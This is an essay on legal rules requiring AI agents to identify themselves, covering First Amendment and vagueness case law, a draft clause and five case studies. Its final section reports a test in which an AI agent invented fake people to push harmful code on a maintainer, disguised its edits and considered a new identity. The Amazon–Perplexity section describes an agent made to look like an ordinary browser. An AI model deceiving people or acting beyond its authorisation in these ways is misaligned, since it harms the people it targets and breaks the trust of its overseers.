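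The Montana case began with political mailers. One criticised support for a higher fuel tax by showing a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). The ruling protects only Bartel, a former legislator, and his political committee from state enforcement of the law. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that it left them free to use AI-generated ads in this year's election.

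These laws applied only to certain messages, a weakness that a plain "I am an AI" rule would avoid. California's covered deceptive content that might harm a candidate but not content that might help one, and Montana's covered only ads meant to damage a reputation or deceive voters. A rule for every automated political call, whatever its message, would have a better chance in court. It would still compel political speech, so a state couldn't count on *Zauderer*.

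Regulating a business does not guarantee the easier test either. *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* (Calvert, 2026) describes a Colorado law that made social media companies warn minors about the alleged health effects of their products. A judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. It would have made the companies deliver the state's contested view of their own product, which is very different from giving their name.

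### The case against making bots disclose themselves

Lamo and Calo argued in 2019 that even a rule that only requires bots to disclose that they are AI could violate the First Amendment. They accepted that such a rule looks harmless, since it doesn't censor bots or name the people behind them.

Their first objection is that a disclosure rule for all bots would fit its purpose badly. It would cover artists who deliberately leave audiences unsure whether an account is automated. It would also fail to prevent much of the damage that political bots do, because that damage comes from their numbers. A thousand honestly labelled bots can still make a politician look popular or flood a discussion with abuse. Similarly, hearing "I am an AI" would not help the restaurant stop Harbour Travel's triple bookings.

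They also worried that if every bot has to identify itself, a website could use the labels to block them all, and so could a foreign government that dislikes what they say. Such blocking is tolerable in commerce, and arguably the purpose of the labels, because a restaurant should be able to refuse automated bookings. It is much more troubling when the bots carry political criticism.

Lamo and Calo's strongest argument concerns enforcement. They imagine an anonymous Twitter account that keeps posting the same criticism of a local politician, who suspects a bot and complains to a prosecutor. To find out, the prosecutor has to identify whoever runs the account. If it is a person, she has broken no law, but she has lost her anonymity to the official she was criticising. Lamo and Calo found no bill that let people prove they were human without revealing who they were.

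Several writers defended narrower laws. The original version of California's bot bill would have covered any bot meant to mislead people about being artificial, including artistic and humorous ones. Weaver (2018), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, supported such a law but wanted a better version. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* agrees that careless labelling rules could silence people and threaten anonymity, but considers the law California passed, which covers only deception over sales and votes, a possible template. *I Smell a Bot* recommends expanding the commercial part of that law, so that the law no longer appears to target political content, and looking for remedies beyond transparency.

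Lamo and Calo also prefer separate rules for particular kinds of bots, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A narrow scope resolves their objection about artists but not the one about enforcement, because a prosecutor investigating an election bot still has to find out who runs the account, however carefully the legislature defined "election".

That objection has become stronger since 2019, when Lamo and Calo thought an accused person could usually prove she was human just by holding a conversation. People now often mistake AI text for human writing, so a conversation proves very little.

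The objection is fairly weak in commerce. If a regulator wrongly suspects that a travel firm's telephone staff are machines, the firm can show that it employs them, and no caller has to give up a secret identity. The rule should therefore cover commercial dealings first. If a legislature extends the rule to politics, it should borrow from the procedure some courts use when anonymous people are accused of defamation online. As Lamo and Calo describe it, the accuser must notify the speaker, identify the statements at issue and produce evidence for every part of the claim. The court then weighs the harm to each side before deciding whether to reveal the speaker's name.

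A certificate like the proof in the Chinese system that He and colleagues describe might also help. It could show, without revealing a person's name, that she wrote a post herself, but only if she could tie the certificate to her own typing. Lamo and Calo pointed out that a prosecutor wouldn't have to accept such proof from a private company. A statute could require prosecutors to accept it unless they had evidence of fraud.

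### When "I am an AI" reveals a person

An anonymous speaker normally loses much less when an agent discloses that it is an AI than when it discloses who operates it. If Adeyemi's agent tells her neighbours it is an AI, they know how the message reached them, but thousands of people could have sent it. If she runs the agent herself and it gives its operator's name, they know she sent it.

In a small group, disclosing that a message comes from an AI can also reveal whose AI it is. Suppose only one of the twelve tenants in a building uses an AI agent, and the landlord knows who she is. An anonymous complaint about the heating that begins "I am an AI" would identify her. Because the landlord combines the label with what he already knows, no rule about the label's wording can prevent this. Exempting private complaints from the duty to identify would help.

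People who use a synthetic voice because they can't speak also need protection. A broadly worded rule might force them to announce an AI at the start of every call, which would be false if they chose the words themselves and could reveal their disability. The duty should apply to systems that decide what to say or do, not to those that only voice a person's own words.

### Which police safeguards still make sense

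The stop-and-identify statutes and the cases on them contain safeguards for human suspects. Some of these safeguards have no purpose when software answers the question, but others still matter because the answer may lead to a person.

| Safeguard in the police rule | For a company's agent | For a private person's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion before the duty begins | Unnecessary, because asking detains nobody | Needed before anyone releases the person's name |
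| Limits on how long and where police may hold the suspect | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| A warning before punishment, as in Arizona | Useful before a large fine | Needed, because she may not know the rule |
| No questions beyond the name | Needed to protect the company's clients | Needed, because the agent may know about her health, money and movements |
| Limits on storing the name, as in New York | Less important | Needed, because software can record every answer automatically |
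| Protection from self-incrimination | Unavailable to companies | Needed |
| Review by a judge | Available when the company contests a fine | Needed before the name is released |

The limit on further questions should carry more weight for agents than it does in a police stop. A suspect who has given his name can refuse to say anything else, but an agent might keep answering because nobody told it to stop, and a clever questioner might persuade it to reveal its user's instructions. The statute should therefore state that an agent has met its duty once it gives the required name and number, and operators should build their agents to stop there.

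Most of these protections depend on whether the operator is a company or a private person, and the practical difference can be small. If Adeyemi starts selling her agent's booking skills to friends under her own name, she is running a business but still has an individual's right to silence. If she forms a company, she loses much of that right under *Braswell*, even though the agent makes the same calls from the same laptop. A statute that gives private people more protection must therefore specify whether it treats a sole trader as a private person or as a company.

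## Wording "identify" precisely enough

The statute must also specify what counts as identifying oneself, regardless of who has to answer. California once left much of that decision to individual police officers, who applied the law to the same man about 15 times.

### Edward Lawson and the jogger

Police stopped or arrested Edward Lawson on about 15 occasions between March 1975 and January 1977. One officer testified that he stopped Lawson on an empty street because it was late and the area was isolated and close to a high-crime area. Another stopped him in a business district, where some businesses were still open, because unknown burglars had been active there. Prosecutors charged Lawson only twice, and he was convicted once.

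In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down, seven to two, a law that made it a misdemeanour to wander the streets "without apparent reason or business" and refuse to identify oneself and account for one's presence to an officer. Ten years earlier, a state appeals court had tried to make the law more definite. Under its interpretation, an officer needed reasonable suspicion before asking, and the suspect then had to provide "credible and reliable" identification, meaning identification that carried a reasonable assurance of being authentic and gave police a way to contact the person later. A suspect might also have to explain his presence if that would help establish who he was.

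California's lawyers told the Supreme Court that a suspect broke the law unless the officer was "satisfied that the identification is reliable". In their example, one officer might accept the name and address of a jogger who carried no papers, while another might make him answer a series of questions about his route. A jogger who gave his name and address but wouldn't discuss his route could therefore be released or jailed, depending on the officer.

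Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, accepted that the reasonable suspicion requirement limited whom officers could stop. But the law set no standard for deciding whether a suspect had then complied. A rule for AI agents that specifies exactly who may ask and when could therefore still fail in court if it doesn't clearly define what the agent has to say.

Lawson's record also suggests how rarely courts get to correct a vague law. Most of his encounters led to no prosecution, so there was no trial at which a judge could review what the officer had demanded. Justice William Brennan added, in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case, that a pedestrian can't know whether an officer has reasonable suspicion and risks arrest by guessing wrong. Most people will do what the officer wants. A small company that gets a stern letter from a regulator may do the same.

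### Fair notice and limits on enforcers

The void-for-vagueness doctrine comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process and has two tests. A criminal law must be definite enough for ordinary people to understand what it prohibits, which lawyers call fair notice. It must also give police, prosecutors and juries at least minimal guidelines, so that they can't enforce it however they like. O'Connor considered the second test more important.

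A rule can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a statute said, "An AI agent shall state any name that an inspector requests." Harbour Travel would know what to do, but the inspector could demand any name. If the statute instead set out two pages of cryptographic settings, an inspector would have no discretion, but Ruth Adeyemi, who runs an agent on her laptop, might not understand them.

Justice Byron White, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, thought California's law was clear enough to survive. He imagined a suspect who answers an officer, "Who I am is just none of your business." White reasoned that this suspect surely knows he has not given "credible and reliable" identification, and that the officer needs no special discretion to see it. He argued that a court should strike down a whole law for vagueness only if it is vague in every application, and should deal with doubtful cases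 as they arise. He also pointed out that the state court had defined the quoted phrase, and complained that the ruling left California unsure how to write a valid law.

White was right about someone who flatly refuses to identify himself, but the jogger does answer, and the state court's definition doesn't specify what he has to say or show. It describes only what good identification achieves. "Reasonable assurance" might mean a driving licence, a library card or a confident manner. If courts settle these questions case by case, someone has to be arrested each time.

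The Supreme Court has since moved further from White's position. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a federal law that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for violent felonies, defined partly as crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury to others. The Court struck down that part of the definition and rejected the idea that a vague provision is valid merely because it clearly covers some conduct. So a legislature couldn't save "shall identify itself" just by showing that an agent that hangs up clearly violates it.

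In *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the Court struck down an ordinance that let police order a group to move on if it included a suspected gang member and stayed in one place "with no apparent purpose". As in *Lawson*, how the law applied depended on what was apparent to the officer. A rule that applied to any AI agent that "appears evasive" would have the same weakness.

Companies are entitled to fair notice too. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Court set aside penalties against broadcasters because the regulator tightened its policy on brief nudity and isolated swear words only after the programmes aired. If a regulator could change what an agent must say, it would have to announce the change before fining anyone for ignoring it.

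### A looser test for businesses

Courts allow more vagueness in rules for businesses. In 1978 the village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required shops to buy a $150 licence if they sold anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called Flipside sold records and jewellery, as well as pipes and "roach clips", which hold the end of a cannabis cigarette. When its owner asked the village attorney what the law covered, the attorney advised him to clear one section of the shop, and he did. Flipside then sued before the village had tried to enforce the law.

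The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982) upheld the ordinance without dissent and set out what affects how clear a law must be:

- **Business rules** face a less strict test. Their subject is often narrow, and businesses can be expected to read the law before acting. They may also be able to ask an official what it means.
- **Civil penalties** allow more imprecision than criminal ones, because a mistake costs less.
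- **A requirement of knowledge or intent** can reduce the problem, since it protects people who break a rule without realising it.
- **Effects on free speech** or other constitutional rights call for a stricter test.

Flipside's lawsuit shows how easily a law can pass the test. The village's guidelines never explained what a roach clip was, but the Court thought the term had a clear enough meaning in the trade and that the owner could easily have looked it up. Village officials disagreed about which items the law covered, and relied heavily on police officers' judgement. The Court acknowledged the risk of discriminatory enforcement but wouldn't strike down the law before anyone had enforced it. It added that the village could issue regulations to narrow the doubtful parts.

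Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, calls these "blunt categorizations". A duty on AI agents shows why, because it regulates businesses, which points to the looser test, but also makes them say something, which may point to the stricter one. A civil rule limited to bookings, sales and payments has a good chance of getting the looser test. The same words would probably face a stricter test in a criminal statute or in a rule that covered political calls.

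White's argument is also more persuasive for civil rules. If a regulator fines Harbour Travel $500 over a doubtful answer, the company can contest the fine without anyone going to jail. It can also ask the regulator beforehand whether "Harbour" is enough or the agent must say "Harbour Travel". A statute could help by requiring the regulator to answer such questions and publish the answers.

### Does a name include a document?

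Alabama's stop-and-identify statute specifies that officers may demand a name, an address and an explanation. Although this seems to avoid California's problem, courts disagreed for years about whether the statute also allowed the officers who arrested Michael Jennings in 2022 to demand a document.

A federal trial judge ruled for the officers, finding that Jennings had broken the statute by not giving his full name. In September 2024 a federal appeals court unanimously reversed that ruling and allowed Jennings to sue the officers, according to ABC News' *Court revives lawsuit of Black pastor who was arrested*. The appeals court relied on its own decision from a year earlier, in which it had found the statute so clear that no reasonable officer could arrest someone for failing to produce physical identification. The trial judge was still unconvinced and referred the question to the Alabama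 Supreme Court. The libertarian Cato Institute was among the groups that joined the ACLU in urging the state court to agree with the appeals court, according to the ACLU's *Jennings v. Smith*.

In March 2026 the state court instead decided that officers may demand a document after an incomplete answer. Sellers wrote that "Alabama law is clear". Two courts had now found the same sentence clear but interpreted it in opposite ways.

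The justices' separate opinions are more useful to a drafter because they try to define a complete answer. Justice Shaw wrote that a nickname doesn't count as a name, nor does a professional title that replaces part of a name, which would rule out "Pastor Jennings". Justice Cook required a given name and a surname, so "Bob" or "Sparky" would not be enough. For an address, he asked whether a letter addressed in the suspect's words would reach the suspect's home, a test that "the blue one down the street" fails.

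Jennings's lawyers argued that a test of whether an answer was "incomplete or unsatisfactory" was as vague as California's. Cook replied that an answer is incomplete only if it leaves out information the statute requires. An officer's doubts about its truth don't make it incomplete. This is a good distinction, and officers can apply it by using the letter test, since two officers who heard the same address would usually agree on whether a letter would arrive.

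The main opinion is looser because it lets an officer demand both details in a form that is enough to "affirmatively identify the suspect". Cook took this to mean only a complete answer, but another court could take it to mean whatever the officer needs to feel sure, which is close to the California law that was struck down.

Cook also reasoned that the statute's list limits the information officers may demand, but not its form. They can't ask for a date of birth, but they can ask for a card that happens to show one along with the name and address. A restaurant could make the same argument about an AI agent. If the statute required the agent to "state its operator's name", the manager might insist on a company certificate, which might also list the directors' home addresses. A drafter who wants a name-only duty therefore has to specify that a spoken or written name is enough.

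The ruling leaves the federal courts to decide whether Jennings can still win damages. Matthew Cavedon of the Cato Institute, which was involved in the case, said Alabama law doesn't require people to carry physical identification, Black Belt News Network reported.

### Authenticity and later contact

California's court wanted identification that was authentic and allowed police to find the person again. Police often need neither at first. Nevada's courts read "identify" to mean stating a name, but an officer still had the suspect in front of him and government records to search.

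An agent's name is of little use without these assurances. If the caller says "Harbour Travel", the restaurant manager needs to know that the call really came from Harbour Travel and where to send a bill next week. Someone drafting a rule for agents therefore wants the same assurances that California demanded.

*Kolender* doesn't forbid asking for them. O'Connor objected that the law set no standard for judging a suspect's answer, and noted that more precise wording was possible and practical. The drafter must replace each aim with a fact that people can check.

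Later contact is the easier of the two. A company's entry in an official register normally includes an address for legal papers. If the rule requires the registered name and the place of registration, the manager can find that address, and nobody has to decide whether the contact details are "adequate".

Authenticity is harder to establish, because any caller can recite a real company's name. The manager also needs something an impostor couldn't supply, such as a booking code that works on the company's own website or a valid digital signature.

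The jogger example is a convenient test for any proposed wording. If two honest enforcers could hear the same answer and reach different results, the wording still leaves too much to the enforcer's judgment.

### Can a technical standard cure the vagueness?

A digital signature does well on the jogger test because software gets the same result whoever runs the check. An inspector who dislikes Harbour Travel can't make a valid signature invalid. Requiring a signature improves on "credible and reliable" but leaves some room for disagreement.

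Suppose an agent signs a request at exactly 3.10 p.m. and the signature expires one minute later. The request reaches two reservation sites after five seconds. The first site's clock is correct, so it accepts the signature. The second site's clock is 90 seconds fast and already shows 35 seconds past 3.11, so it rejects the signature as expired. Both sites acted reasonably, but the statute can settle the matter by making validity depend on the true time when the agent sent the signature.

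A bigger problem is that a recipient may not trust a valid credential. A reservation site may verify an agent's signature and still refuse it because the site doesn't recognize the web address behind the signature. That is a sensible business decision, but it shouldn't lead to a fine. If a statute required a credential "acceptable to the recipient", compliance would again depend on which recipient the agent dealt with. Sites should be free to turn agents away, but the regulator should consider only whether the credential was valid.

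Standards also change, so a statute that names one version may soon require outdated security. If the statute refers to a standard "as amended from time to time", a private group of engineers could change the legal duty without a legislative vote. A regulator could instead publish a list of accepted versions and give operators several months before each new version takes effect. *Hoffman Estates* suggests that courts will accept this way of clarifying a business rule, and the delay would avoid the unfairness in *Fox*.

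Fair notice is a separate difficulty. A company that sells agent services can find out what a signature standard means, just as Flipside could look up "roach clip". Adeyemi isn't in that trade, so a court would probably expect a statute to tell her in ordinary words what to do, for example to get a code from an approved service and have her agent give it.

A technical standard can therefore remove most of the vagueness, at least for businesses. It doesn't make the answer useful, because a fraudster can also sign validly from his own web address, so the statute also has to require that the credential lead to a registered name.

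### Five possible wordings

The table compares five ways to word the duty. Its last two columns are predictions about vagueness challenges only.

| Wording | What counts as compliance | Who decides | How an agent can comply emptily | As a crime | As a civil rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Identify itself" | Unclear | Each enforcer, until a court narrows it | "I'm Ava" | Probably fails | May survive if a regulator defines it |
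| "Identify itself credibly and reliably" | Whatever convinces the listener | The listener or the inspector | A confident story told to a trusting listener | Fails under *Kolender* | Doubtful without detailed regulations |
| "State that it is an AI" | A plain statement that it is an AI | Anyone with a recording | Any truthful answer, since it names nobody | Probably survives | Survives |
| "State its operator's registered name" | The operator's name as the register gives it | Anyone who has a recording, the register and proof of who ran the agent | The name of a company with no money or staff | Probably survives if the law defines "operator" | Survives |
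| "Present a credential valid under a named standard" | A credential that passes the standard's check | Software | A valid signature from an address created that day | Probably survives for businesses | Survives |

Nevada's nearly identical wording, "identify himself", survived, but its courts could narrow that phrase to a name because a person normally has one. An AI agent may have a product name, an operator and a principal. If a court tried to save an "identify itself" statute by reading "itself" literally, it would probably require only the agent's own name. The law would then be valid, but an agent could comply by giving a name such as "Ava" without identifying its operator or principal.

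Adding "credibly and reliably" is meant to rule out such answers, but a fluent liar may satisfy the restaurant manager while an honest agent with a poor telephone line does not. Detailed regulations could make the phrase workable in a civil rule, but the regulations would then define the duty, and the legislature might as well have enacted them.

**"State that it is an AI"** is much easier to judge. When Gausen and colleagues checked a sample of GPT-4o's grades, they found only two mistakes, both clear disclosures that it had marked as failures. A regulator that automatically issued fines based on such grades would occasionally punish a company for a correct answer, so a person should listen to the recording before a fine is issued.

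The statute should require the agent to use the term "AI" or its equivalent in the language of the conversation. "I'm a virtual assistant" is ambiguous, because some people who do office work remotely use the same job title.

**"State its operator's registered name"** gives the manager somewhere to send a complaint. But the public may know a company by a different name. If Harbour Travel's legal name were "HT Leisure 4 LLC", an agent that gave only that name would comply without helping the manager recognize the company. Two companies in different states may also have the same name. Requiring the trading name and the place of registration solves both problems in a few words.

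The wording also depends on the definition of "operator". If Harbour Travel hires Lark Calls to make the call, each could claim that the other was the operator, so the statute should define the operator as the business whose agent is speaking.

**"Present a credential valid under a named standard"** is the most precise of the five wordings, but it doesn't suit an ordinary telephone call because the manager can't check a digital signature by listening. It would also be the harshest if violating it were a crime, because a failed server or an expired key could make an honest operator an offender. A criminal version would need to require intent.

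The most practical duty combines parts of these. The agent states that it is an AI and names its operator, and the operator provides a way to confirm the name, such as a credential. This should easily be definite enough for a civil rule that applies to businesses. The larger penalty for giving a false name should require proof that the operator did so knowingly. That requirement also makes a vagueness challenge less likely to succeed where the fine is highest.

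### Vague questions

If the duty begins when somebody asks, the rule also has to specify which questions count. Otherwise, operators don't have fair notice of when their agents must answer. Utah requires a "clear and unambiguous request", which leaves open what makes a request clear.

Gausen and colleagues give a more detailed answer that builds on their distinction between "Are you a human?" and "Are you my girlfriend?" The table gives an example of each type of question in their proposal.

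| Type of question | Example | Must the AI disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Am I talking to a robot?" | Yes |
| A check during role-play | "Are you a wizard and an AI?" | Yes |
| Pressure to deny being an AI | "If you're a good assistant, you'll admit you're human." | Yes |
| About a role | "Are you a woman?" | No |
| Hinting at human experience | "How many cats do you have?" | No |
| Unrelated | "What's your favourite colour?" | No |

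The proposal works well for companion apps but is less suitable for commerce. Gausen and colleagues treat "Are you a maths tutor?" as a question about a role, to which an AI may answer yes. But a patient who asks "Are you a doctor?" usually wants to know about medical training and a licence. A statute can exclude such questions from the duty to identify, but it shouldn't suggest that the agent may answer them however it likes, since ordinary laws against deceiving customers should still apply.

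The question about cats exposes another gap. A suspicious manager might ask it as a test, and an agent that replied "Two, both tabbies" would mislead the manager without breaking the rule. The European Commission's approach would cover this, because it expects disclosure whenever the other person is likely to be confused. But operators would find that standard much harder to apply, and an inspector could easily disagree with their judgment. The narrower trigger is better for a duty backed by fines, since the manager can still ask directly whether the caller is human.

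Some questions could fit more than one type. "Are you a real woman?" might be about gender or about being human. An operator should have its agent disclose in such cases, because an unnecessary disclosure adds only a sentence, while omitting a required one may lead to a fine.

None of these types covers the question in the restaurant, "Who is calling?", so the statute should list it. The listed questions should be examples, and the rule should also cover any words that a reasonable listener would take as asking the same thing. If the list were closed, an operator could train its agent to recognise the listed questions and evade variants such as "Who's this?"

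The word "reasonable" need not make the rule vague again, because the test concerns the words on the recording, not how suspicious or satisfied the manager felt. Two inspectors who heard "Who's this?" would almost certainly agree. An operator that still worries about missing a question can have its agent give the information at the start of every call, much as Utah's safe harbour encourages.

### A draft clause

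The clause below is a civil rule for commercial dealings. Its sums and time limits are suggestions. The word "runs" will cause some disputes when several companies share control of an agent, so the regulator should publish examples.

1. **Duty.** This section applies when an AI agent deals with another party about a sale, booking or payment. If that party asks who or what the agent is, the operator must ensure that the agent promptly states, in the language of the conversation:
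   - that it is an AI;
   - the operator's registered name, place of registration and any trading name; and
   - a reference number for the contact.
2. **Questions.** A party asks who or what the agent is by using words that a reasonable listener would understand as asking whether it is human or who runs it. Examples are "Are you human?", "Who is calling?" and "Which company are you from?" A question only about a role, such as "Are you my girlfriend?", does not count. An operator whose agent gives the required information at the start is not liable for missing a later question, unless the agent gives a false answer.
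3. **Checking.** For 90 days, the operator must let the other party confirm the name and number free of charge. A credential is enough if it leads to the registered name and was valid when sent, under a standard that the regulator listed at least six months earlier.
4. **Limit.** This section gives nobody a right to a document, a customer's name or any further answer.
5. **Private names.** A person who runs an agent only for their own affairs may replace the operator's details with a code from a service that the regulator has approved to hold names. So may a business whose name would reveal a customer's health.
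6. **Penalties.** The regulator may fine an operator up to $500 for each failure. The limit is $10,000 if the operator knowingly had its agent give a false name, or let a failure continue for 14 days after receiving a written complaint.
7. **Definitions.** An "AI agent" is an AI system that carries out tasks for someone by acting on other systems or dealing with other people. It does not include a device that only voices a person's own words. The "operator" is the business or person that runs the agent taking part in the contact, even when working for someone else. Anyone who sells an agent's services is a business.

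## Applying a draft rule to five cases

Under the draft clause, an AI agent that deals with someone about a sale, booking or payment must, when asked, state that it is an AI, who runs it and a reference number. A drafter can look for weak points by putting the same questions to very different cases:

- Would anyone have suspected the agent?
- Could they have asked it who it was?
- Would a name have helped them?
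- Could they have checked the name?
- Who would have answered for a refusal?

The restaurant call and the anonymous political writer below are invented. The other three cases are real, but no rule like this applied to them, so any account of what such a rule would have changed is partly guesswork.

### A restaurant booking

The clause suits the restaurant call best. The manager already suspects a machine after four bookings in the same voice, but doesn't have to suspect anything to ask, "Who is calling?" Harbour Travel's agent can give everything the clause requires in about ten seconds.

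If nobody turns up for dinner, the manager can confirm the reference number with Harbour Travel and send it the bill. If the agent hangs up instead of answering, the regulator can fine the company, provided someone can trace the call to it.

The regulator could borrow from RealityTest for its test calls. RealityTest is a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that tests whether AI systems disclose their identity when asked. It covers five languages in text and speech, according to AISI (2026). A similar set of calls would help catch operators whose agents answer properly in English but not in Spanish.

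Two gaps in the clause show up if the story changes slightly and Harbour Travel hires Lark Calls to telephone the restaurant. The clause treats Lark Calls as the operator, so the manager hears only that name. After a missed booking, the manager needs to learn who hired Lark Calls, but the clause gives nobody a right to a customer's name or to any further answer.

The same thing happens if Ruth Adeyemi runs the agent on her own laptop and gives a code in place of her name. The draft never specifies when the service that holds her name must release it, so the restaurant could be left with a valid code and an unpaid bill. An extra clause could fix both problems:

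> **Release.** Despite the limit on customers' names, a party that shows it lost money through a sale, booking or payment may ask the operator or the approved service whom the agent was acting for. Whoever holds the name must notify that person or business before releasing it. If the person or business objects within 14 days, a court decides whether to release the name.

The draft also leaves out the provider's duty to sell agents that can state their operator's name, and the drafter should add it.

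### Perplexity's shopping agent on Amazon

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose AI agent can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise retailers. Amazon alleged that the agent logged in to customers' accounts and that Perplexity made it look like an ordinary Google Chrome browser. Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

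Amazon won a temporary injunction on 9 March 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order on 16 March, the day before it would have taken effect, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

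On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. It held that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the site under the federal law, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. No federal appeals court had previously applied that law to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

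The ruling concerned only a preliminary order, so it didn't end the lawsuit. Retail Insight Network adds that the judges limited the ruling to the evidence before them and set no broader principles about AI agents.

The draft clause would have worked poorly here. Amazon needed to know which visits came from the assistant and which came from a person clicking. It didn't need Perplexity's name, since it already knew whom to sue. Suspicion is a poor way to sort the visits because the assistant works inside the customer's own browser and account. Amazon would do better to ask every visitor automatically whether an assistant is acting.

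The clause doesn't clearly allow a website to ask an agent to identify itself. It defines a question as "words that a reasonable listener would understand", but a website would send a coded request that no human hears. The drafter should expand the definition to include automated requests in a format the regulator has listed. The agent could then reply with a signed company name, which Amazon's software could check.

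It is also unclear who the operator is. The opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), describes the assistant sending screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity could borrow the court's reasoning and argue that the user "runs" the assistant. If that argument succeeded, millions of shoppers would each owe the duty, and none could reprogram the assistant to comply.

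The court was deciding who counts as entering a website under an anti-hacking law, but an identification duty has to bind whoever can make the agent answer. The definition should therefore treat a company as the operator if its service chooses the agent's actions for a private user.

The penalty needs work too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant ignores the same automated question on 10,000 visits in one day. At $500 for each failure, Perplexity could owe $5 million for one programming mistake. Counting all failures with the same cause as one would avoid this, but then a large company could ignore the rule for $500. A better rule would count them as one until the operator receives a complaint, and then allow a fine for each day the fault continues.

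Even a perfect answer might harm the people using the assistant, because once Amazon can recognise Comet's visits, it can block them all. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, says retailers face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar, but the ruling doesn't require them to help agents get in. A required name would make blocking by software much easier, and Perplexity would then lose access to the store because it had identified Comet honestly.

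The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* notes that the institute and the ACLU had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws. An identification rule could give Amazon much of the control that reading would have given it. To prevent this, the AI AGENT Act pairs identification with a right of access. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a platform that turned away an agent would have to report the refusal, which would be open to review, to the Federal Trade Commission. A legislature that requires agents to identify themselves on large platforms should probably settle their right of access in the same law.

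### An anonymous political writer

Daniel Osei, a porter at a county hospital, opposes the county's plan to close the maternity ward. He fears for his job, so he has an agent on his laptop write and publish thirty posts a day under the name "Ward Watch". The county official behind the plan replies to one post, "Are you a bot? Who runs this account?"

The official has decent grounds for suspecting an AI, because few people write thirty posts a day, and asking is easy. But a name would mainly help the official and Osei's employer. Readers can judge the argument about the ward without the name.

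The draft clause doesn't apply because the posts have nothing to do with a sale, booking or payment, so the agent can ignore the question. This is the right result, given how strongly the First Amendment protects anonymous political speech. A suspicion trigger would be worse, since the people most eager to call an account suspicious are often those it criticises. Checking the answer would also reveal Osei's identity, and he would have to pay any fine personally.

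If the agent had to disclose only that it is an AI, readers might reasonably give less weight to the number of posts. But Lamo and Calo's objection about enforcement would still apply, because an official who suspected a false denial would have to find Osei to prove it.

Suppose one post asks readers for $10 towards leaflets. The clause does cover payments, and a donor has a good reason to ask where the money is going. Osei may give a code if he runs the agent "only for their own affairs", but collecting other people's money may not fit that description. The drafter should state that it does when a private person raises small sums for a cause. If the official then pretended to be a donor, he would learn only that Ward Watch uses an AI and has a code. Under the release clause, he would also have to show that he had lost money before anyone considered giving him Osei's name.

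Because the clause is so narrow, a consultancy could run 400 accounts posing as local residents who support the closure, and none of them would have to answer either. Each account might look ordinary, so people wouldn't reliably suspect them. The social media company is more likely to detect them because it can compare when and how the accounts signed up. A legislature that wants to stop such campaigns needs a separate law against coordinated deception, with stronger protection for lone writers like Osei.

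### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

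In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project by inventing several people and using them to press the maintainer to accept it. One of the fake accounts was "masquerading as another human user" to endorse the submission, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

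The maintainer refused the code. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) again reported that the incident caused no real-world harm.

Of the five cases, this one most resembles a police stop. People had specific grounds for suspecting wrongdoing, because they could point to the code. They could also use a public discussion to ask the account who it was.

A name-only duty would still have failed. The agent had already supplied invented names and could easily have supplied another. The maintainer could have compared the new name with the other accounts, but the agent controlled some of those too.

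The truthful answer, "the AI Security Institute" (AISI), would have been very useful. The unauthorised activity took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI contained it within about an hour of discovering it. If a member of the public had known to contact AISI early on, staff might have stopped the test up to three days sooner. But AISI hadn't expected its agent to approach strangers, so it would have had little reason to program in an answer.

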